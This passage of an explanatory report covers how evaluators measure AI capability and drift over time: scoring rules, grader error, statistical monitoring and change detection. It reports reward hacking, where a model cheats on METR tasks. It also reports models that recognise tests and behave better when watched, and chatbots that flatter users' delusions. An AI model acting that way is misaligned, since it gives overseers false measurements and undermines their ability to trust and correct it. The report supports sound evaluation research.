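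Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated assumes it would otherwise have done as well in them as in its honest attempts, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. For Sol, discarding them also left several of the longest tasks with no data. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, assumes the model would never have solved those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh. Counting it as success measures the model's ability to get a passing result by any means.

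METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Each published interval is calculated under one scoring rule, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which rule to use. METR believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

Keeping the same rule for every model doesn't fully solve the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an 11.3-hour horizon puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. A new model that cheats more often than an older one can get a shorter horizon under METR's usual rule, even if it is just as capable of honest work.

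The result also depends on how much cheating METR catches. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, suspicious runs are flagged by AI models, keyword searches and staff, then reviewed by several people. If a run passes a task by cheating and nobody notices, it counts as a success, so better detection would lower the scores of an unchanged model.

### A correction to the curve

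A published result can change even if nobody runs the model again or regrades its answers. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and for each model it fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic curve. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting method also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR (2026) describes this as a mistake. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

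The penalty raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made progress look slightly faster than it was. A strong model completes most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve. If it completes 80% of two-hour tasks, its horizon is 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 8 hours if β is 1 and 9.3 hours if the penalty lowers β to 0.9. For a weak model, the data mainly determine the lower part. If it completes 20% of eight-minute tasks, its horizon is 8 ÷ 4^(1/β) minutes, which falls from 2 minutes to 1.7 with the same change in β.

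If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals five to six weeks of progress. The larger danger is mixing corrected and uncorrected values. Suppose an older model has a published horizon of 15 hours, which the correction would reduce to 12. If its successor's corrected horizon is 13 hours, a reader who compares the published numbers will see a decline instead of an improvement. METR had kept the original results, so it could recalculate the horizons of all the models it had evaluated.

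Other reasonable choices can matter more than this correction did. METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered the same model's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

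METR found that most such alternatives stayed within its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. Opus 4.6 was especially sensitive because it was near the limit of the test. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the far end of a strong model's curve, and METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Whether a grader's errors cancel

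Kaplan argues that a biased AI grader can still detect drift if its biases are the same before and after the model changes, because they cancel in the comparison. He says the grader would miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

We can check this with a simple model. Suppose a grader flags a share s of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is p, the measured rate is

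f + (s − f)p.

If s and f stay the same, the measured change is (s − f) times the true change. False alarms add the same amount to both sessions, so that part of the error cancels, but missed cases shrink the change. If a grader caught 77% of harmful answers, as Kaplan's medical grader did, and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones, a true rise from 10% to 20% would appear as one from 10.4% to 17.8%.

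Kaplan is therefore right that the grader can detect a change and its direction, provided its error rates stay constant and it flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones. But the measured size of the change will be wrong, and so will any equivalence bound. With this grader, a bound of 4.2 points would rule out only true changes larger than about 5.7 points.

The grader's error rates can also change when the grader stays the same. A newer version of the model might give equally harmful advice in more careful language. Suppose the true rate stays at 20%, but the grader now catches 60% of harmful replies instead of 77%. The measured rate would fall from 17.8% to 14.4%, and the evaluator would report an improvement that never happened. This can happen even if the grader still recognises many of the harmful replies, as long as they have become harder to recognise.

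The evaluator can check for this by having people label replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote them. This takes a lot of labelling. Even with 100 truly harmful replies from each version, the check would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in s only if s fell by about 18 points or more.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a newer version detects tests more often, its results can change even if the evaluator keeps everything else the same.

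Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it takes the task to be real and in 2% when it recognises a test. A version that recognises the test 20% of the time will misbehave in 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.4%, of test runs. If the next version recognises it 60% of the time, the test rate falls to 5.2%, although users would see no difference. Even if misbehaviour in real use had risen from 10% to 14%, the test rate would still have fallen from 8.4% to 6.8%.

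*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it in the written reasoning, and acting on it. Models seldom mention that they are being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found such remarks in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that leading models make them very rarely, but says these models probably sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

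Researchers find much more awareness of testing when they test for it directly. Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, as Claude Mythos Preview could in the experiment described earlier. These results measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show how often it thinks about testing unprompted.

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments that inserted or removed remarks about testing in a model's reasoning, or compared replies with and without them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on the answers of open-weight models. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning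 about being in a test made models less likely to act covertly, so part of the apparent benefit of training against covert action may come from models recognising the test.

Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activity to make them treat a prompt as more or less like a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and even in different directions, depending on the model. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction and would have to measure the effect for each model and behaviour.

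Ordinary training can change evaluation awareness between versions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which remarks about testing became much more common after training meant only to improve capabilities. The review also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test in their reasoning.

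One check is to remove the replies that mention a test and repeat the analysis. The study of 15 models did this for its main result, a gap between how models responded to hints from users and hints from tools. For Kimi K2.6, the gap widened slightly, from 0.215 to 0.241, so stated awareness of being tested did not explain it. Kaplan compared his questions by how much they resembled tests and found that answers to the most test-like ones had drifted at least as much as answers to the others. Neither check can rule out an effect of unstated awareness.

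Kaplan describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An outside customer can't do this without access to the model's internals, but can make test prompts more like real requests.

### Linking old and new measurements

The simplest protection is to keep the procedure fixed. An evaluator should save the questions, prompts, harness, sampling settings, grader, scoring rule and analysis code, and record the exact version of each. Keeping it fixed stops working when a test becomes too easy, its questions leak into training data or a provider withdraws the model used as the grader.

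When the procedure has to change and the old model A is still available, the evaluator can test A alongside the new model B under the new procedure and ignore A's old score. METR (2026) did this in January when it introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on its old scale. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

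METR reports that the new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals. This suggests there were no large discrepancies, but the intervals are wide enough that the new procedure could have raised every model's estimate by a modest amount and still left each one within its old interval. The average change across all 14 models would be a more sensitive check.

A retired model C, which has only an old score, is harder to compare with B. If the evaluator has tested A under both procedures, she can estimate the difference as

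(B − A under the new procedure) + (A − C under the old procedure).

This method uses four scores instead of two. If each score comes from a different set of 500 questions and the rate is near 90%, the standard error rises from 1.9 points to 2.7, and the minimum detectable change rises from 5.3 to 7.5. The method also assumes that the new procedure shifts all three models equally. Astra's results with the two harnesses show that this assumption can fail badly, so it is better to link the scales with several models of different ability.

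A fixed reference model can reveal accidental changes in the procedure. The evaluator keeps her own copy of an open-weight model, with a fixed configuration, and tests it in every session. If the deployed model's score falls by 4 points and the reference model's falls by 3, the estimated change in the deployed model is a fall of 1 point. The subtraction adds noise, as it does with a linking model. It also can't correct for anything that affects only the deployed model, such as a greater tendency to recognise tests or a new style that causes grading errors.

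If only the grader has changed, the evaluator can regrade the stored answers. Suppose the old grader marked 10% of last year's answers as harmful and the new grader marks 15% of this year's. If the new grader also marks 14% of last year's answers as harmful, the rise attributable to the model is 1 percentage point instead of 5. The evaluator can also rescore stored answers after correcting a scoring rule, as Chen and colleagues did when they removed the formatting marks from GPT-4's code. Stored answers can't show how an old model would have answered new questions or performed with a new harness. Testing that requires running the old model, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn it.

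## Monitoring a deployed model over time

A provider can change a deployed model at any time, so an evaluator has to keep testing to detect changes. Each test can raise a false alarm, and the usual 5% limit on the chance of one applies only to a single test. Monitoring needs methods that limit false alarms over the whole series of tests without taking too long to detect real changes.

### False alarms add up

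Suppose an evaluator runs daily tests on an unchanged model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. The probability that 20 independent tests produce no false alarms is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so she has a 64% chance of at least one. Over a year of daily tests, she should expect about 18 false alarms.

She could instead add each day's replies to a growing sample and retest the whole sample. Successive tests then share most of their data, which makes false alarms less frequent, but the chance of at least one is still about 25% after 20 tests and approaches 100% if she keeps testing indefinitely.

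If she plans exactly 20 tests, she can divide the 5% by 20. This raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.0, and the minimum detectable change from 2.8 to about 3.9. But monitoring usually has no planned end, so she has no number to divide by. Engineers who monitor production lines have the same problem, and they usually choose the average time they want between false alarms.

### Adding up small deviations

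Testing each day separately also wastes information. A week of slightly high refusal rates may be good evidence of a change even if no single day's rate is significant. The cumulative-sum detector, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of such deviations.

The evaluator first expresses each day's result xₜ as a distance from the baseline average μ, in units of the usual day-to-day standard deviation s:

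zₜ = (xₜ − μ) / s.

She then updates two sums, one for rises and one for falls:

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Lₜ = max(0, Lₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k).

The upper and lower sums both start at zero, and the analyst raises an alarm when either exceeds a threshold, h. The allowance, k, is usually half the shift she wants to detect. If the model hasn't changed, subtracting k pulls both sums back towards zero. With k = 0.5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation makes the upper sum grow by about 0.5 a day.

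Suppose a model normally refuses 10% of harmless questions, and the evaluator asks 200 new ones each day. She expects 20 refusals, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The table shows a week of results with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Day | Refusals | z | Upper sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 26 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 28 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 28 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
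| 7 | 27 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The alarm comes on day 7, although no single day reached the 29 refusals needed for significance at the 5% level. The sum was last at zero on day 1, which suggests the rise began on day 2.

A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of days before one of the sums raises an alarm:

(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²), where d = δ − k and b = h + 1.166.

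δ is the true shift, in standard deviations. With no shift, each sum raises a false alarm about every 338 days, so the two together raise one about every 170. With a shift of one standard deviation, the alarm takes about 8 days. Raising the threshold to 5 extends the time between false alarms to about 470 days and the detection delay to about 10.

A single-day test would need a threshold of 2.75 standard deviations to go 170 days between false alarms. At that threshold, it would take 25 days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The single-day test and the cumulative sum both take about two days to detect a sudden shift of three standard deviations, so the cumulative sum helps mainly with small, lasting changes.

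The 170 days is an average, and there is roughly a 15% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days. If the evaluator monitors ten unrelated behaviours this way, she should expect a false alarm about every 17 days.

These figures also assume she knows the baseline, which is optimistic when the record is short. An estimate of μ from 16 days will typically be off by a quarter of the daily standard deviation. An error of that size cuts the average time between false alarms from 170 days to about 74. She also needs null tests on different days to estimate s.

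### Betting that the model has changed

Some tests keep their false-alarm rate no matter how often the evaluator checks the results or when she decides to stop. Richter and colleagues' auditing test does this by treating evidence as winnings in a fair game.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the model has changed. Each new prompt goes to both the baseline model and the current one, and a scoring function gives their replies scores b and b′. The prompt multiplies the gambler's money by

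1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).

The function φ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the baseline. Its values stay between −½ and ½, so the gambler can never lose everything.

If the model hasn't changed, b and b′ come from the same distribution, so φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average. The average multiplier is then 1, and no strategy makes money in the long run. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. The test raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole series is at most 5%.

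Suppose the baseline refuses 5% of prompts and the current model refuses 15%. Let φ be 0.2 for an answer and −0.2 for a refusal. The money grows by 40% when only the current model refuses (14.25% of prompts) and shrinks by 40% when only the baseline refuses (4.25%). Otherwise it stays the same. At these rates, the money typically reaches 20 after about 115 prompts. In practice it takes more, because the network first has to learn which way to bet.

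To ignore small changes, Richter and colleagues divide each multiplier by e^ε, where ε is the tolerance. They define the distance between two behaviour distributions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network φ can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The gambler can therefore expect to make money only if the change is larger than the tolerance.

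They first tested for changes in toxicity, with the tolerance set to zero. They took three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, trained away their safety behaviour and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Versions that had changed more needed fewer prompts.

The check for false alarms used 24 runs of 4,000 prompts for each original model. A false-alarm rate below 5% in 24 runs means at most one false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than this check.

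The distance is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers set the tolerance by measuring familiar differences. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings moved its toxicity distribution by 0.0038. They then trained five copies of the model on ordinary tasks such as translation and describing code, and all five became more toxic on average. One was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With 4,000 prompts and low tolerances, the test detected all five every time. As the tolerance approached a copy's true distance from the original, the test detected that copy less often, as intended.

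For translation into Spanish and French, they set the tolerance at 0.0072, the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model built for many languages. The test found a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. This was an easy case, because Aya scored 0.297 on a standard measure of overlap with reference translations and Llama 3 scored 0.168. A routine update is unlikely to change a model that much.

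The test needs a baseline reply for every new prompt, so an outside evaluator must collect enough of these replies before the provider withdraws the old version. The test can also be slow to detect a change that comes late. In the refusal example, a gambler who placed the same bet for 500 prompts before the model changed would typically have only 0.016 units left. Reaching 20 units would then take about 270 prompts after the change instead of 115. A cumulative sum avoids this delay because it never falls below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

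### Detecting any change with one token

Tests of behaviour can take hundreds of replies, so checking many models every hour becomes expensive. A cheaper approach is to look for any change in a model's outputs, whether or not it affects behaviour that people care about.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some providers also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which contain much more information than the token itself. If a token's probability falls from 30% to 25%, detecting the change by sampling would take well over a thousand replies, but the log-probability shows it almost directly.

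The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding on the servers. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests in two periods and calculates

S = average over tokens of |a₁ − a₂|,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two averages for a token. Shuffling the requests between the periods shows how large S gets by chance.

To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, with changes ranging from a single step of further training to severe damage. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their log-probability method scored 0.92 with ten requests per period. A test with 100 algebra questions scored 0.88, and an earlier method that compares longer replies scored 0.67. The intervals for the first two overlap, so the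 log-probability method's clearest advantage is its price. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer replies.

The method was especially sensitive to deleted weights. It reliably detected the removal of 0.1% of them, whereas the algebra test needed about 6% to be removed. All the methods were worse at detecting training that adjusts only a small set of added weights, probably because it changes the model much less.

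Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of these changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of an endpoint, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower.

Their alarm rule was much stricter than the one used in the laboratory. It compared each day with the next and required S to exceed 1, meaning the listed tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of more than 2.7. S also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the 37 alarms. But the rule would miss many smaller changes, as well as a gradual change that was never large from one day to the next. Finding no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints therefore doesn't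 show that OpenAI didn't change those models.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 alarms. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, which makes the alarms more plausible but doesn't confirm any particular one.

The main limitation is access, since only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also block requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

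### Prompts with two almost equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, which Chauvin's group presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes a detector that needs only the output token. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied. If two tokens are in contention, the probability of the first is

σ(g/T),

where g is the gap between the model's internal scores for them, T is the temperature and σ is the logistic curve.

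Suppose a small change to the model moves the gap from 0 to 0.02. At temperature 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, which is almost impossible to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%. If the first token had started ahead by 1, its probability at temperature 0.01 would be almost exactly 100% both before and after the change. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change grows without limit when the tokens are tied and falls to zero when they are not.

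The detector finds these prompts by trial and error. It tries short random inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that don't always produce the same first output token. It samples each chosen input 50 times as a baseline, then three times at every later check.

Three samples from one prompt are not enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The detector therefore averages over five prompts. On altered versions of nine small open models, it scored 0.9 on the same scale from guessing to perfect, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best method without log-probabilities scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

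The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, including some where they had to pay for reasoning tokens. The method fails if a provider hides the start of the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin also reports that many endpoints behave differently at exactly temperature 0 than just above it. The cause has not been established, but the difference suggests that some providers treat zero as a special case, so a monitor that uses it may not be testing quite the same configuration that users get.

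In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the detector found eight changes that lasted at least four days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two others involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced at about the same time, but they occurred at other providers, so the changelog only weakly supports them. The other five have no outside confirmation.

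### Different outputs and different conduct

Showing that a model's outputs have changed is easier than showing that its behaviour has changed in a way that matters. An evaluator can look for any difference using whichever prompt is most sensitive to changes in the model, even a meaningless one. But to find out whether the model's medical advice has become more harmful, the evaluator has to ask medical questions, grade the answers and collect enough of them to detect a meaningful increase in harm.

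Some alarms will be harmless. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had altered how the software converts the model's output into text. Even a real change in the weights may not affect the behaviour users see. For example, training on 75% harmful advice barely changed the answers Kaplan's Qwen model gave with reasoning on.

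A model's behaviour can change without triggering a detector. If a provider makes replies shorter without altering how they begin, a test of the first token will miss the change. Tests of behaviour can miss changes too. Richter and colleagues warn that theirs is not designed to find a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts rarely contain that trigger. A one-token detector might detect the training that installed the backdoor, but it wouldn't show what the training had done.

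Chauvin and colleagues suggest running the cheap detector often and using its alarms to decide when to run a larger evaluation. This saves money, but the evaluator still needs a baseline, recorded before the alarm, for every behaviour she may want to compare.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports Claude Sonnet 5's answers to political questions asked every day through Anthropic's chat interface, along with a question about when the model's training data ended. The model usually answered January 2026, but on six of 29 days it answered August. On those six days its comments were 16% longer (82.5 words or similar units, against 71.0), and it rated proposed reforms as having smaller effects. Its ratings of presidential actions hardly differed in size or confidence.

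The researchers compared the six days with every other way of choosing six from 29, and found p-values below 0.001 for both comment length and the reform scores. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but here they coincided with independent differences in its writing. The six days also had a gap in the middle, when the model went back to answering January. A different model or configuration therefore probably served the requests on the six days. This would have changed the results of a study of reforms, but mostly not those of a study of presidential actions.

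### Two readings of one model name

An evaluator who tested Sonnet 5 on only one day of that period would have had a 21% chance of picking one of the six unusual days. If she then compared that day's result with a test from another month, she might have mistaken a change that ended within a week for a lasting one.

The same uncertainty affects the best-known recent comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. Graders scored the chatbots' replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and treating delusions as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

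The August 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 came from the original run of SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues ran their own conversations in early October and compared the results on the 14 opening prompts that both runs had used. Kaplan mistakenly describes the two runs as tests by one team. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but by October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar ratio.

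The size of the reversal depends on the grader. The comparison used GPT-5's grades for both months. When people graded the October conversations, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by 2.6 to one (5.05 against 1.95 on the study's intensity scale). That is still the opposite of the August result, but the ratio is much smaller than ten to one.

GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both runs, so a general change in the simulated user, the grader or the procedure is unlikely to explain the difference in ChatGPT-5's results. Given this and the size of the difference, ChatGPT-5's behaviour on these prompts probably really differed between the two runs.

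Two readings can't show whether the behaviour changed suddenly or gradually, or whether it went back and forth in between. They also leave the normal month-to-month variation almost unknown, since the 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. A small test every week would have narrowed that interval.

Kaplan notes that none of the drift studies he reviews, including this one, states how small a change it could have detected. The closest he found to a null test was in the GPT-4 comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who reported that the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

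A change in the model itself should not have been surprising, because Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI says refers to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. A name that refers to a fixed version is a better choice for customers who want stability, but the suspected changes that Chauvin's group found suggest that this may not be enough.

The programming interface was also a poor substitute for the chatbot. Harmful behaviour from GPT-4o scored 12.7 through the programming interface and 7.4 in the chat interface, although OpenAI provides the endpoint for testing the model people chat with. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy in how far xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of racial pseudo-science. On the web, scores ranged from 10 to 92 with an average of 33, and two weeks later they were between 70 and 75. Through the programming interface,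 the average was 24.8 both times. Someone who monitored only that interface would have correctly found no change there but missed the change that most users experienced.

### Faults that users noticed first

Providers also miss changes, even though they can test their models more thoroughly than outsiders can. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic initially couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August.

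The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it started on 5 August. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it worse on 29 August, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. The second fault sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third came from a software bug that could discard the most likely next token under certain conditions.

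Average success rates are poor at revealing faults like these. Suppose a model normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, but on 60% when a request is misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 points. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 980,000 questions before the fault and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,450 questions before and 2,450 after would be enough. The test questions also have to go through the same routing as users' requests, or the fault won't affect them.

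One-token monitoring would not have helped much in the early weeks. Because 0.8% of requests were affected, a day's 24 hourly checks would have had less than a one in five chance of reaching a wrong server. If a check had done so, the method would have averaged that reply with 23 normal ones.

Users were in a better position to notice the routing fault. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while it lasted had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had whole conversations with a worse model while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It planned more sensitive tests and continuous testing on the systems that serve real users.

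Anthropic also added checks for unexpected characters. A check for a specific symptom can be far more sensitive than a general quality score. If Thai characters normally never appear in English answers and a fault puts them in one answer in 1,000, then 3,000 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The effect on an average quality score would be negligible. But someone has to know what to look for, and Anthropic added this check after the fault had occurred.

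Something similar happened in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in its programming tool:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short.

All three affected the configuration, and Anthropic had reversed or fixed them by 20 April. The programming interface was unaffected, so monitoring it would not have detected the problems. Anthropic's own use and evaluations did not reproduce them at first, partly because unrelated internal experiments hid the bug.

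The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means 3 percentage points on a test with an 80% success rate, detecting it with 80% power would typically take about 1,400 questions, even if both prompts were tested on the same questions. One of many evaluations could show a drop by chance, but the similar result for two models makes that less likely. Anthropic could easily remove the instruction, so it didn't need much certainty to act.

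Complaints can also be false alarms, because people notice bad days and read about other people's. OpenAI investigated reports that Codex, its programming tool, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the Codex team, reports that the team did not conclusively find a large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team instead blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged. A provider can use such complaints to choose what to test, then run that test on new tasks with both the current and the earlier configuration.

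## Judging a change of pace from a few successive models

Each leading developer releases only a few models a year, so claims that AI progress has sped up or slowed down rest on few data points. The usual method is to plot each model's score against its release date and look for a change point, the date when the level or slope of the series changes.

Most of these claims use either METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. Analysts usually plot the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling is an equal step upwards.

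### Fitting a line with a bend

A straight trend has the form y = a + bt, where y is the score and t the release date. A broken-line trend adds a bend:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ),

where τ is the date of the change point. The slope is b before that date and b + c after it, so the pace changes by a factor of (b + c)/b. Anthropic compares slopes in a similar way for its own models.

To fit the broken line, an analyst picks a candidate date and finds the values of a, b and c that minimise the total squared distance between the line and the scores. She repeats this for other dates and keeps the date with the smallest total.

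A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting c to zero makes them identical. The analyst has to decide whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain. If she chose the date before seeing the scores, she can divide c by its standard error and use the normal threshold of 1.96. If she searched for the date, she has in effect run many tests and kept the most striking result.

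Suppose the true trend is straight and the record contains many evenly spaced scores with independent noise of known size. Searching the middle 70% of the record for a bend raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 18%. The rate doesn't rise further because neighbouring dates give nearly the same result. Raising the threshold to about 2.5 standard errors brings the rate back to 5%, but makes the smallest detectable bend about a fifth larger.

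With only a few models, simulation is safer than a formula. The analyst generates many straight trends with the real release dates and a realistic amount of noise, runs the whole search for a bend on each, and records the largest bend found. Comparing the bend in the real data with these shows whether noise alone could plausibly have produced it.

### How one model can double the slope

Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and the first six score 100, 103, 106, 109, 112 and 115. If the seventh scores 118, the scores follow a straight line with a slope of 12 points a year. If it scores 124 instead, a broken line with its bend at the fifth model has a slope of 11 points a year before the bend and 23 after it, so a single score makes the pace appear to double.

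Moving the bend to the sixth model makes the fit perfect, with a slope of 12 before it and 36 after it. Analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to compare trends. It measures how badly the line fits and adds a penalty for each extra parameter. But no penalty can outweigh a perfect fit, so an analyst should also require several models on each side of a bend.

Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points. The bend at the fifth model is 1.8 times its standard error, and the bend at the sixth is 2.2 times. A search would pick the bend at the sixth model, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96 but not the higher threshold that a search requires.

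A record this short is also likely to miss a real acceleration. Even if the analyst knew in advance that any change would come at the fifth model, she would detect a true doubling of pace only 43% of the time. The pace would have to rise by a factor of about 2.6 for her to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With three more releases, a factor of about 1.8 would be enough.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

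Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) judges trends by how well they predict later models, which is a better test than how closely they fit past ones. The researchers used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that they built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

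They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. The second used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. The third could be straight or have one bend, depending on the BIC. The other five curved upwards by different amounts, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date.

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. They then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

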